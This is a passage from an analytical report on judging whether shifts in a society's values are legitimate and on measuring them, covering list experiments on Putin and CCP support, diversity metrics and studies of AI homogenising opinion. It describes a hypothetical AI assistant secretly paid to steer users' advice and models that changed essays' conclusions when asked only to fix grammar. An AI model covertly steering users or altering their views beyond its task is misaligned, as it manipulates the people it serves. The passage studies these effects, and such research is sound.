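A public health campaign against smoking reaches people who never asked for it, so they are as passive as Finley. It still passes Williams's test if its claims are accurate, because a smoker who learns that the health ministry paid for the advertisements to put him off cigarettes gains no reason to smoke. Kanwal and Tran add that health authorities consider the wish to smoke a fair target because they see it as partly a product of addiction and misinformation. That defence needs to be used carefully, since any propagandist can claim that the old values were the distorted ones.

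The hardest case is a good change brought about by manipulation. Suppose abolitionists had forged a plantation diary that turned a million readers against slavery. On Ammann's account the process was illegitimate, because the forgers took control of the information readers had to reason with. Yet readers who discovered the forgery could have found plenty of genuine testimony, so their opposition to slavery might well have survived Williams's question. Both verdicts can be right, because the forgers wronged their readers even though the readers reached the correct conclusion. The remedy would be to expose the forgery and let people reconsider, without trying to restore their old opinions. Ammann's standard would also forbid pressing a button that magically turned everyone against war, unless the button worked through a process that was legitimate for everyone involved. She would rather lose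 some good changes than give up the standard and risk much worse ones. The danger of losing good changes grows if a monitoring body has the power to block them.

### Questions an assessor could answer

Both accounts rest on facts that an observer can investigate, at least in part. Four questions cover most of them:

- Who benefits? The assessor finds out who paid for the influence, who gained money or power from it, and whether the people who changed are better off by the goals they had before.
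- Were rival views available? It is not enough that the law allowed them. The assessor needs to know how many people actually met them, in a form that their supporters would recognise.
- Could people leave? This includes ignoring the message, quitting the group and refusing to comply, and what happened to those who did.
- Does support survive learning how it was produced? The assessor can give a random half of a survey sample an accurate account of the influence and compare their answers with everyone else's.

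Recent work on AI uses similar criteria. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, allows influence that serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. An assessor therefore needs more than evidence of influence to identify manipulation. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes the requirements for disclosure, reversibility and the person's considered approval stricter the more power an AI system has over what people come to want. A leaflet would then need less scrutiny than an assistant that most of the country talks to every day.

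One answer to the fourth question is stronger evidence than the other. If support collapses when people learn where it came from, it probably depended on concealment. If support survives, the view may be well founded, or the influence may have been as thorough as successful brainwashing. A loss of support doesn't always indicate corruption, either. Williams allowed that a reasonable person could think every effective social order depends on some deception, in which case even a decent society would lose some support under full disclosure.

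### One campaign and two assessors

In a hypothetical country, the government can no longer afford its care homes. For five years it secretly pays television writers to write characters who are devoted sons and daughters looking after their ageing parents. It also secretly pays the maker of a popular AI assistant to favour home care when users ask what to do about a frail parent. Families who choose a care home lose a tax allowance. Over that time, the share of adults who think children have a duty to care for their parents at home rises from 35% to 60%. Newspapers publish criticism of the idea throughout. Researchers then tell a random half of a survey sample about the payments. In that half, 52% say children have this duty, compared with 60% in the other half.

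Two honest assessors, Ruth and Tomas, accept all these figures. Ruth thinks the change is mostly legitimate. The treasury saved money, but many old people also got to stay at home as they wished. Critics could publish, the allowance was small, and disclosure removed only 8 of the 25 points the belief had gained.

Tomas thinks the government corrupted its citizens' values. Most of the new carers are daughters who gave up paid work. Nearly everyone watched the dramas but few people read the critics, and poor families needed the allowance. He also distrusts the 52%, because many of them had already left their jobs to look after a parent. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

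More data would bring the two closer to agreement. They could look up how many people read the critics, how much the allowance mattered to poor families, and how people who never became carers responded to the disclosure. But data can't settle whether the comfort of the old excuses the burden on daughters, or how many people must come across a rival view before it counts as available.

Their politics may decide those points, as Newey predicted. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, studied how people judge "nudges", such as changing which option applies by default. American adults and practising policymakers both found nudging in general more ethical when the examples suited their politics than when the examples conflicted with their politics. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the partisan cues. A monitor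 could likewise hide from its assessors which cause a campaign promotes, but then they could not tell who benefits. It might do better to have Ruth and Tomas also judge an opposite campaign, in which a government uses the same methods to promote care homes, and have each explain any difference between their verdicts on the two campaigns.

### What a process test cannot catch

Suppose that over forty years the people of a rich country gradually stop caring about famine abroad. Nobody planned this or profits from it. Charities still advertise, anyone can still donate, and people who learn how their indifference grew are not troubled. The answers to all four questions are reassuring, yet these people's grandparents would have been appalled, perhaps with good reason. Williams's test applies only when somebody's power produced the belief, and Aytac deliberately leaves out domination by impersonal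 forces such as markets and social norms. Ammann's criteria cover more cases, because a person can lack control over a change that no one is steering. But people absorb many of their values from their surroundings without choosing them, so a monitor that applied her criteria strictly would flag many ordinary changes in values.

A process test also passes terrible values that people adopt freely. A man who seeks out a genocidal ideology, hears the objections and could leave at any time meets both of Ammann's criteria. Under the definition used here, his values are not corrupt, because nobody manipulated or coerced him and no institution failed him, but that doesn't make him less dangerous. A society that wants warning of people like him also has to judge outcomes, despite the problems with the baselines this requires.

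Finally, evidence of how values changed does not last. The government in the example could shred its contracts with the television writers, and within a decade many viewers would think they had always believed in a duty to care for their parents. An assessor who arrived then could still measure what people value, but would have little evidence left for answering the four questions.

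## Measuring what people value when they may hide it

People misremember their earlier views, so showing that a society's values have changed requires answers collected before the change. The few surveys that have asked the same questions for decades provide the best long record of values, but respondents may understand a question differently from one decade to the next, and some have reason to lie.

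### The long-running surveys

The World Values Survey is a network of national research teams that give the same questionnaire to samples of adults. Since 1981 it has recorded the views of more than 450,000 people in 120 countries, according to the Policy Institute at King's report *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. The teams ask respondents which qualities children should learn at home, whom they would not want as neighbours, how much they trust other people and institutions, and whether acts such as divorce or cheating on taxes can ever be justified.

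The teams run their surveys in waves several years apart. The eighth began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page. Under the European Values Study's *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (2023), the European part is a joint survey that continues into 2027. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, have already analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples, including answers on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. With waves this far apart, a country is surveyed about every five years at best, so a change that takes three years could be over before anyone measures it.

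The General Social Survey covers only the United States. NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, has run it since 1972, in most years at first and roughly every second year since 1994. Its questions cover trust, religion, race, the roles of men and women, confidence in institutions, and whether people with unpopular opinions should be allowed to speak in public. NORC has kept the wording of many questions the same for half a century.

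Both surveys mostly question new people each time, so they can show that a population's values changed, but not which people changed or whether younger people with different values replaced older people who died. A panel survey can distinguish these cases because it returns to the same people. Boukes's *World Value Survey* project in the Netherlands includes a panel with measurements in 2012, 2020 and 2026, so researchers can compare each person's answers over time.

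### When the same question stops meaning the same thing

A survey question can change meaning even when its wording stays the same. Since 1972 the General Social Survey has asked whether a Communist should be allowed to make a speech in the respondent's community. Many Americans then would have thought of a nuclear-armed enemy, while a young respondent today may think of a harmless eccentric. If more people now say yes, they may value free speech more or just be less afraid of Communists. The question about AI will have the same problem. Flanders and Nungsari point out that AI can stand for scientific progress, surveillance, lost jobs or concentrated power, and it may stand for something else by the next wave.

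Differences between countries are even harder to interpret. Truex (2025) says in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* that Chinese views on democracy are difficult to assess because the term is contested and the Communist Party has tried to take it over. Two people who both call democracy important may therefore want opposite things. Respondents may also understand surveys differently. Truex quotes Yasheng Huang, who has found that some Chinese respondents treat a questionnaire like an exam and try to guess the standard answer.

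Researchers can check for some of this. The World Values Survey has asked people how essential various features are to democracy, such as free elections and people obeying their rulers, which shows what respondents mean by the word. Researchers can also give random halves of a sample different wordings. When the General Social Survey did this with questions on public spending, far more Americans wanted to spend more on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". The two halves had the same values on average, so the difference came from the wording. A monitor could run such a test whenever it suspects that a word has changed its meaning, but it can't run one for past years such as 1972.

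### Kuran's model of hidden preferences

Even if people understand a question perfectly, they may not answer it honestly if they are afraid. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Timur Kuran (1989) used preference falsification to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone. In his model, each person has a private preference, what she wants, and a public preference, what she tells others she wants. She might lose her job or her freedom if she opposes the government openly, but the danger shrinks as more people do it, because the police cannot arrest everybody. Pretending to support the government is also uncomfortable, and the more she dislikes the government, the more uncomfortable it is. Her threshold is the amount of open opposition at which she would rather speak than go on pretending.

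Suppose that nine of the ten workers in a factory privately want the government gone. One of them speaks out whatever the others do. The other eight will speak once 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 of their colleagues have done so, and the tenth worker is loyal and never will. Only the first worker speaks, because the other eight each need at least two colleagues to speak before they do. A pollster who asked openly would find 10% opposed. Then the police beat the brother of a worker whose threshold was 2, and he becomes angry enough to join a single colleague. Now two are speaking, which brings in the other worker with a threshold of 2, then the one with a threshold of 3, and so on until nine are speaking. Public opposition has risen from 10% to 90%, although the same nine people wanted the government gone throughout.

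Events in East Germany in 1989 fit this pattern. In January its leader, Erich Honecker, predicted that the Berlin Wall could still be standing in a hundred years. In late September several thousand people marched in Leipzig. On 9 October about 70,000 did, and the police held back. The Wall opened a month later. The Soviet Union had signalled that it would not send troops, which made protest less dangerous, and each march that ended peacefully made the next one safer. Officials, foreign experts and the protesters had misjudged the government's position because they could see only the preferences people expressed in public.

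The model is better at explaining why such events are surprising than at predicting them. Nobody can observe people's thresholds in advance, and afterwards one can always propose thresholds that fit what happened. But the model can still help a monitor avoid a serious mistake. Someone who tracked only public statements in East Germany would have concluded that values changed enormously in a few weeks, when mostly people had become more willing to speak. Asking people afterwards doesn't help much either, since those who joined last have good reason to say they always opposed the regime.

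*On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* argues that counting the people who refuse to answer can be a misleading way to measure fear, because refusals could fall as fear rises. A slightly nervous person says "don't know", but a frightened one realises that this could sound like mild criticism and declares her support instead.

### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people reveal a view without telling anyone that they hold it. Suppose 85% of 1,500 people say they support the ruling party when asked directly. Researchers also randomly split them into two groups of 750. They show the control group four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy hiking", and ask how many are true, but not which ones. The treatment group gets the same four statements plus "I support the ruling party".

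The control group's answers average 1.9 and the treatment group's average 2.5. Chance decided who went into which group, so both groups should agree with about the same number of harmless statements. The fifth statement must account for the difference:

2.5 − 1.9 = 0.6, or 60% support.

The gap between 85% and 60% suggests that a quarter of the population only pretends to support the party. The method works just as well for a statement about values, such as "Minorities should have equal rights."

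The researchers cannot tell what any one person thinks unless she agrees with every statement or with none. Someone in the treatment group who answers "none" has revealed that she doesn't support the party. Researchers therefore look for a set of harmless statements that few people would accept or reject in full.

This privacy costs precision. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95% margin of error is

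1.96 × √(0.9²/750 + 0.9²/750) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percentage points either way. The direct question, put to all 1,500 people, has a margin of less than 2 points. Halving the list's margin would take four times as many respondents. A monitor that compared two such lists from different years would have a margin of about 13 points on the change, so it could detect a collapse in support but not a slow decline.

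The calculation also assumes that people count honestly and that adding the fifth statement does not affect how they count the other four. Research on Vladimir Putin's popularity has cast doubt on the second assumption.

### Putin's popularity and artificial deflation

*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports a series of list experiments from 2015 to 2022. The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, ran them in face-to-face surveys of about 1,600 people each. In January 2015, the control group saw the names of three other politicians and reported supporting 1.11 of them on average. The treatment group saw the same names plus Putin's and reported supporting 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81% supported Putin, compared with 86% when people were asked directly. Chance could easily produce the five-point gap between the two estimates.

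In 2020 and 2021 the gap was between 9 and 23 points. State security agents had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the authorities had arrested him when he returned to Russia, so people plausibly had more to fear. Taken at face value, some of the lists implied that Putin's true support was only 40%.

But Frye and colleagues had also run placebo lists, which replaced Putin with someone Russians have little reason to lie about, such as the late Cuban leader Fidel Castro. If support for Castro is lower in a list than in answers to a direct question, fear is an unlikely reason. The researchers call this error artificial deflation, which happens when people count fewer of the items they agree with as the list gets longer. They also tested the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a former Communist presidential candidate.

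| Person | Survey | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from list | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro | 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin | March 2021 | 63% | 44% | 19 |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Navalny | March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin | June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
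| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

If the gap for Castro is entirely deflation, adding it back to the estimate for Putin roughly corrects that estimate. The corrected figure for March 2021 is 66%, slightly more than the 63% who declared their support. For June 2022 it is 77%, which is 7 points below the direct answer, a difference within the margin of error. In 2022, Frye and colleagues also tried a list with statements about the respondent's own life instead of other politicians' names. Deflation was even worse, with gaps of 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

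Frye and colleagues find it more plausible that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested than that the lists exposed widespread fear, though they do not rule out some concealment. Fear does not easily explain why Russians would hide their dislike of Castro and Brezhnev about as much as their dislike of Putin, or why people seemed willing to admit supporting Navalny just after his arrest.

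Deflation may differ between politicians, although the correction assumes it is the same for all of them. One theory is that careless answers pull all estimates towards 50%. That would fit Putin's drop from 84% to 63% in June 2022, but not Castro's from 56% to 34% in March 2021, which went well past 50%, or Grudinin's from 30% to 18%, which moved away from it. Frye and colleagues also cite an online list experiment in which the list inflated Putin's support. A monitor therefore has to run its own placebo lists each time rather than borrow a correction from another survey.

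Changes over time may be easier to measure than levels, because an error that stays the same cancels out of the comparison. Between June 2021 and June 2022, as Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the share of Russians who said they supported Putin when asked directly rose by 15 points. The estimate from the list experiment that used past Russian leaders rose by the same amount.

### Support for the Chinese Communist Party

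For *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick ran two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people and quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. The harmless statements they used were ones nobody could check, such as "Being frugal is a virtue".

When asked directly, about 95% of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but the estimate from the lists was 65% to 70%. Between 85% and 89% agreed when asked directly that China's system of government is better than any other, compared with just over 50% using the lists. Carter and colleagues regard the list results as upper limits on true support, because some people may distrust any online questionnaire.

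They report no placebo list, however, and Frye and colleagues found a gap of 31 points for Castro with their second type of list. The gap for Xi is no larger than that, and the one for the system of government is only a few points larger, so deflation could explain much of the drop. Deflation cannot explain why nearly 40% said through the lists that fear kept them from protesting, against 8% who said so directly, because it would have lowered the list figure. But the two questions were not quite equivalent, because the direct one went only to people who had said they would not protest, and they had to choose between fear and support for the government's policies as the reason. In the list version, people could agree that they were afraid without making that choice.

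Careless counting could push both results in the directions Carter and colleagues found. If half the respondents picked a number at random, a true figure of 95% would show up as about 73%, and a true 8% as about 29%. Carter and colleagues checked for carelessness by asking about harmless preferences both directly and in a list, and about half the respondents failed the check. But dropping those people barely changed the main results, which suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain them.

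Other studies of China mostly find that people exaggerate their support, but they disagree about how much. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) surveyed 1,602 people online and found that 90.4% said they trusted the central government when asked directly, while the list experiment put the figure at 76.7%. For local government, the gap was only about 5 points. Both list estimates used the same control list, so deflation alone would not obviously produce a larger gap for the central government. But with roughly 530 people in each group, the difference between the gaps could be due to chance. An earlier face-to-face list experiment by Wenfang Tang, part of the World Values Survey in China, found a gap of 4 points. Carter and colleagues object that its harmless items were easy to verify, and that interviewers in face-to-face surveys have seen people count items on their fingers.

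Truex concluded in February 2025 that surveys almost certainly inflate support for the party, but that the party probably still has broad support. He added that nobody had yet combined a good national sample with a valid technique for sensitive questions. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) came closer, with a face-to-face list experiment on 12,156 people from a national survey. An estimated 23.4% trusted county officials, compared with 37.8% who expressed trust in them when asked directly in a different national survey. The larger sample cut the margin of error to 5 points, but the experiment covered county officials rather than the party leadership, and the two surveys used different questions.

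Li and colleagues also found that concealment can mislead researchers about causes. When asked directly, people with health insurance or a pension were more likely to say they trusted county officials, which suggests that welfare programmes win trust, but this relationship disappeared in the list data. A monitor that relied on direct answers could credit a policy with changing attitudes when the policy had only changed what people were willing to say.

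### Views that have really changed

A list experiment can detect people who hide what they believe, but not people whose values propaganda has changed, because they honestly give the same answer to a list as to a direct question.

The Chinese surveys contain a possible example. Even in the lists, college-educated people were 10 to 20 points more supportive of the government than those who had finished only early middle school. Carter and colleagues suggest that the party's changes to the school curriculum may have worked, or that graduates may be grateful for a job market that favours them. The list results fit either explanation.

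Psychologists have developed tests that try to measure attitudes people may not state, by timing how quickly they link a word such as "government" with good or bad words. Carter and colleagues warn that a quick positive response may reflect an absorbed threat of punishment rather than support for the government. But even a test that could distinguish the two would register real support in someone whom propaganda had converted.

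Private opinion also eventually moves away from ideas that people cannot express in public, according to Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a set of notes on Kuran's later book. If parents hide their belief that women should have the same education as men, their children may never hear the idea, and so may never think of it.

In the earlier example, 85% declared support for the ruling party and the list put real support at 60%. Suppose that twenty years later both figures are 85%. The party may have governed well and won over its critics honestly, or it may have controlled the schools and the press until hardly anyone could imagine an alternative. In both cases, the gap that indicated preference falsification would have disappeared.

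## Measuring belief diversity and what its loss shows

If propaganda or a dominant adviser wins most people over, the range of views in a society should narrow, even when everyone answers surveys honestly. Belief diversity, or how widely and evenly a population is spread over positions, is therefore an obvious indicator to try. Existing surveys contain much of the data, but the result depends on how a monitor measures the spread.

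### Variance, entropy and the effective number of positions

Suppose a survey asks how far people agree that minorities should have equal rights, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely). Variance is the average squared distance from the mean answer. If a quarter of the population gives each answer, the mean is 2.5 and the variance is

(1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²) / 4 = 1.25.

Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to guess what a randomly chosen person answered. It does not depend on how far apart the answers are. To calculate it, one multiplies each answer's share *p* by the natural logarithm of *p*, adds up the results and reverses the sign. Entropy is zero if everyone agrees and highest if people are evenly spread. Few people find entropy values intuitive, so it helps to raise *e* to the power of the entropy, which gives an effective number of positions. This is the number of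 equally popular positions that would produce the same entropy. If people are evenly spread over four answers, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the effective number is 4.

Now suppose the people in the middle move outwards until half the population answers 1 and half answers 4. The effective number falls from 4 to 2, but the variance rises from 1.25 to 2.25. Someone monitoring the effective number would report that diversity had halved, while someone monitoring the variance would report that it had nearly doubled.

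| Share giving each answer (1 / 2 / 3 / 4) | Effective positions | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 4.0 | 1.25 |
| 50 / 0 / 0 / 50 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 0 / 50 / 50 / 0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 10 / 10 / 10 / 70 | 2.6 | 1.04 |
| 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 2.6 | 1.04 |

The last two rows are the most worrying. They show two countries with the same scores on both measures, although 70% of people fully support equal rights in one and 70% reject them outright in the other. If the first country turned into the second between two surveys, neither score would change. A monitor therefore has to publish the full distribution of answers along with any summary of it.

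### A model of beliefs that echo

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) presents the most developed argument that AI could cause a loss of belief diversity. AI models learn from what people write, pass on what they have learned to other people, and then learn from what those people write. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this loop entrenches people's existing beliefs.

In their mathematical model, one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person repeatedly measures it with random error. Her private belief is the average of her measurements. Her aggregate belief, the only one she reveals, combines that average with what the adviser tells her. The adviser combines everyone's aggregate beliefs and announces the result.

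Each person treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it includes her own earlier opinion. So she counts some of her evidence twice and becomes too confident. The adviser picks up her excess confidence and passes it on to everyone, including her.

Whether this matters depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives to each person's stated confidence and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the adviser's, where 1 means taking it at face value and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. Suppose the adviser has one unit of unearned confidence. Each person takes on λ₂ units of it, and the adviser then takes back λ₁ times that amount from each of *N* − 1 people. After one round trip, the original unit has become

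(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units.

If this product is below 1, the echo fades and new measurements eventually pull all aggregate beliefs to the true value. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while confidence from new measurements grows only in proportion to time, so the aggregate beliefs settle on a value fixed largely by early errors. The paper prints this theorem with the symbol for private beliefs, but it makes sense only for aggregate beliefs, because private beliefs are plain averages of a person's own measurements and always approach the truth. Beliefs converged on the truth in 15 simulated runs with the product at 0.9, and always converged on something else in 15 runs with the product at 1.1.

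How easily the threshold is crossed depends on how trust changes with group size. With 100 people and one adviser, slightly more than a tenth of full trust in each direction is enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. If the adviser gives all its users together the weight of one fully trusted person, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the product equals λ₂ however many users there are. Lock-in then happens only if people treat the adviser as more confident than it is. The theorem also doesn't show how wrong the final belief will be. If thousands of people contribute to the early rounds, their errors largely cancel, and the group might lock in an answer that is very nearly right.

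Some evidence suggests that people trust AI models less than the models defer to them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a contested motion with an AI model. The average gap between their positions halved, from about 3.5 points on the rating scale to 1.7, mainly because the AI gave way; human opinions barely shifted. However, λ₁ requires the model to carry the new view to other users, and a model that gives way in one conversation doesn't necessarily do that.

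The model has a deeper problem when applied to values, because it assumes a true answer and moral questions may not have one. Qiu and colleagues say that on these questions a population could converge on harmful beliefs, such as support for slavery, but their equations don't represent harm. The double-counting still applies to values, because someone who keeps hearing her own moral opinion from an adviser she thinks is independent may become surer of it than her reasons justify.

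### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language. They had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The same model played an expert authority that read all 100 opinions and summarized them. Each simulated person then reconsidered their opinion. One of the four topics was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis. Opinions on this began in two camps and averaged near the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. After 200 rounds, nearly everyone was at about 0.9. Opinions on the other topics also ended near one extreme, and the result held across eight runs.

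All the participants were copies of one model, though, which may itself have made them converge. *More Is Not More* (2026) reports that simulated people drift towards shared ways of framing an issue even when nobody tells them to seek agreement. Qiu and colleagues also gave their simulated people no new evidence during the simulation, so nothing could have corrected a mistaken group.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, give further reason for caution. They based 1,238 simulated people on respondents to the World Values Survey and placed each on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Each simulated person then had about six one-on-one debates on topics such as the retirement age. Under the stricter of two criteria, only 1.9% to 6.4% of the simulated people moved away from the values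 they had shown in their first two conversations, depending on which of three AI models played them.

Yet the population's values ended up badly distorted. The share with moderate values on both scales fell from 19.8% in the assigned profiles to between 6.6% and 13.0%, while the share with traditional, survival-oriented values rose from 10.3% to between 18.4% and 39.2%. Most of this distortion was present before anyone could drift, because more than half of the simulated people failed to express their assigned values from the start. The simulated people are therefore weak evidence about how humans influence one another.

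The result still illustrates a problem for monitoring real people. A panel survey that begins after an influence has taken hold could find hardly anyone changing, even though the population is already very different from what it was. Total diversity might not have collapsed either. In the simulations by Atif and colleagues, several rare combinations of values became more common as the moderate ones disappeared.

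### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real-world data from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. They used an AI model to list concepts such as "climate change" in each conversation, and a clustering program to arrange about 5.4 million concepts in a tree. The more closely related two concepts are, the smaller the branch they share.

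Their main measure, lineage diversity, compares random pairs of concepts. For each pair, one finds the smallest branch that contains both and divides the number of concepts in the whole tree by the number in that branch. Then

lineage diversity = 1 − log(average of these ratios) / log(size of the tree).

In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair has only the trunk in common, the ratios of tree size to shared branch size are all 1, and diversity is 1. If every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts, the ratios are 1,000 and diversity is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, diversity is 0. Unlike entropy, this measure counts a move from "income tax" to "sales tax" as smaller than one from "income tax" to "prayer".

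The formula is very sensitive to repetition. If 99% of pairs are unrelated and 1% are identical, the average ratio is about 10,000 and diversity drops to 0.33. A burst of interest in one election could therefore look like a large loss of diversity. The measure also captures topics rather than opinions, so two users who ask for help defending opposite views on abortion count as similar.

The researchers first asked whether diversity fell over time, focusing on concepts connected with morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden. Diversity in these concepts fell among GPT-4 users and rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. For all concepts together, it fell in both groups. People may have moved some kinds of work between the models, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference in value-laden topics.

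They then looked at the dates when the website switched to a new model version. If newer versions have absorbed more recent human opinions, the loop should strengthen at each switch, and the diversity trend should bend downwards. Most other influences change gradually and would not cause a sudden bend. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could test. But at one of the GPT-3.5 switches, four of the six measures showed no significant change, and one of those four pointed upwards.

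Finally, they followed the heaviest users individually, between 181 and 272 people depending on the measure, and adjusted for language, time and habits of use. All six regressions linked new versions to lower diversity, but only two of the results were significant. The result for the main measure fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07).

This is suggestive at most, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on newer text. It may be better at programming or refuse more requests, and either could change what people ask about. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments.

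### Uniformity in what people write

There is better evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike, although some of it concerns only style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts. When AI models polished human-written texts, the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, while the content mostly stayed the same. After ChatGPT's release, complexity also became more uniform in Reddit stories, local news and computer-science abstracts. Rising AI use predicted this change in the stories and abstracts. These findings concern style, and people who write alike may still hold different beliefs.

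Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found effects on opinions too. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and allowed 55 of them, chosen at random, to use an AI model. About half of the 55 let the AI write much of the text. This group's essays were similar to one another, and the proportion that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without AI. Those who used the AI only for information or advice wrote essays as varied as those written without it. Participants chose how much to use the AI, however, and those with no firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

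A second test avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and compared the students' own revisions with those of three AI models. The students made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger changes, all in much the same direction. The models sometimes altered an essay's conclusion even when told only to correct the grammar. For example, one student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, and a model's grammar edit removed the "perhaps" and added that the country needed to introduce the cars efficiently first.

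If people let AI argue for them, public debate could lose many of its arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang et al., 2026) compared 1,039 essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five AI models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the AI models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and dropping the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this, and others wrote about religious purification or how standards differ between cultures. Even when asked for variety, a typical model covered only about half of the human arguments. The comparison probably overstates how much variety would be lost among ordinary people, because editors who commission a debate look for contributors who disagree.

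*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 19 studies of creative work and found that using generative AI led to a small but statistically significant average increase in similarity. The increase was largest when the task was to solve a defined problem. The paper also found signs that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI, though *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) notes that this finding rests on few studies.

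It is less clear what happens when people and AI models exchange opinions. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) passed statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease around a grid of 25 positions for eight rounds. At each position, a participant picked the statement that the neighbouring positions would most likely agree with and rewrote it. The final variance was 0.45 with only human participants and 0.20 when half were AI, by which point statements denying the risk had vanished. But the researchers ran each of these versions only once. The statistics reported for 21 runs with only AI participants imply that results typically varied by about 0.3 from run to run, so chance could easily account for the gap. Gaubert and colleagues call the variance a polarisation index, which suggests that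 a lower figure is better, though someone worried about lost diversity would consider it worse.

AI can also bring people with different views into contact. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could switch groups and AI suggested messages for them to send. The suggestions could reduce people's tendency to sort into like-minded groups. Diversity within each group can therefore rise while the population's overall mix of views stays the same. A monitor would need to measure diversity both within groups and across the population.

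### When agreement comes from learning

A fall in diversity may be good. As the British came to reject slavery, the effective number of positions on it must have fallen close to 1. The number would also fall close to 1 in a country where almost everyone had adopted a genocidal ideology.

The model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* has the same ambiguity. Below the threshold, everyone's aggregate belief approaches the truth, so disagreement disappears there too. Measuring only the loss of diversity therefore cannot show which side of the threshold a society is on.

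The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the variance of those guesses. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites this standard result to explain why diversity is useful. If the true answer is 10 and two people guess 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The variance is 9. The group's average guess is 11, and its squared error is 10 − 9 = 1. Diversity helps here because the two mistakes partly cancel. But if both people learn that the answer is 10, the variance and the error both fall to zero, so losing diversity does not always make a group less accurate.

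Even opinion change caused by AI can resemble learning. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares attitude changes in 4,088 conversations between people and AI models with changes in earlier deliberative polls. The changes were correlated across issues. If the polls are a fair guide to what informed people conclude, some of the convergence that AI produces is desirable.

To help tell whether people reached a shared view through different experiences or took it from one source, a monitor can ask for their reasons and count the distinct arguments, as Kim and colleagues did with essays. The first group should give a variety of reasons, while the second may repeat the same few. Repeated reasons would be evidence of a single source but not proof, because one very good argument can also convince everyone. People may also appear to agree out of fear, which a monitor can check for with list experiments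 before concluding that their values have converged.

### Corruption that leaves diversity high

Values can also lock in without becoming uniform. Tomašev and colleagues model a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns the user's values from past behaviour and pulls the user back towards them. Meanwhile, circumstances change, and the values that suit them change too. In the long run, a user's values lag behind by

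(*a* + *u*) / (*u* × *w*) steps,

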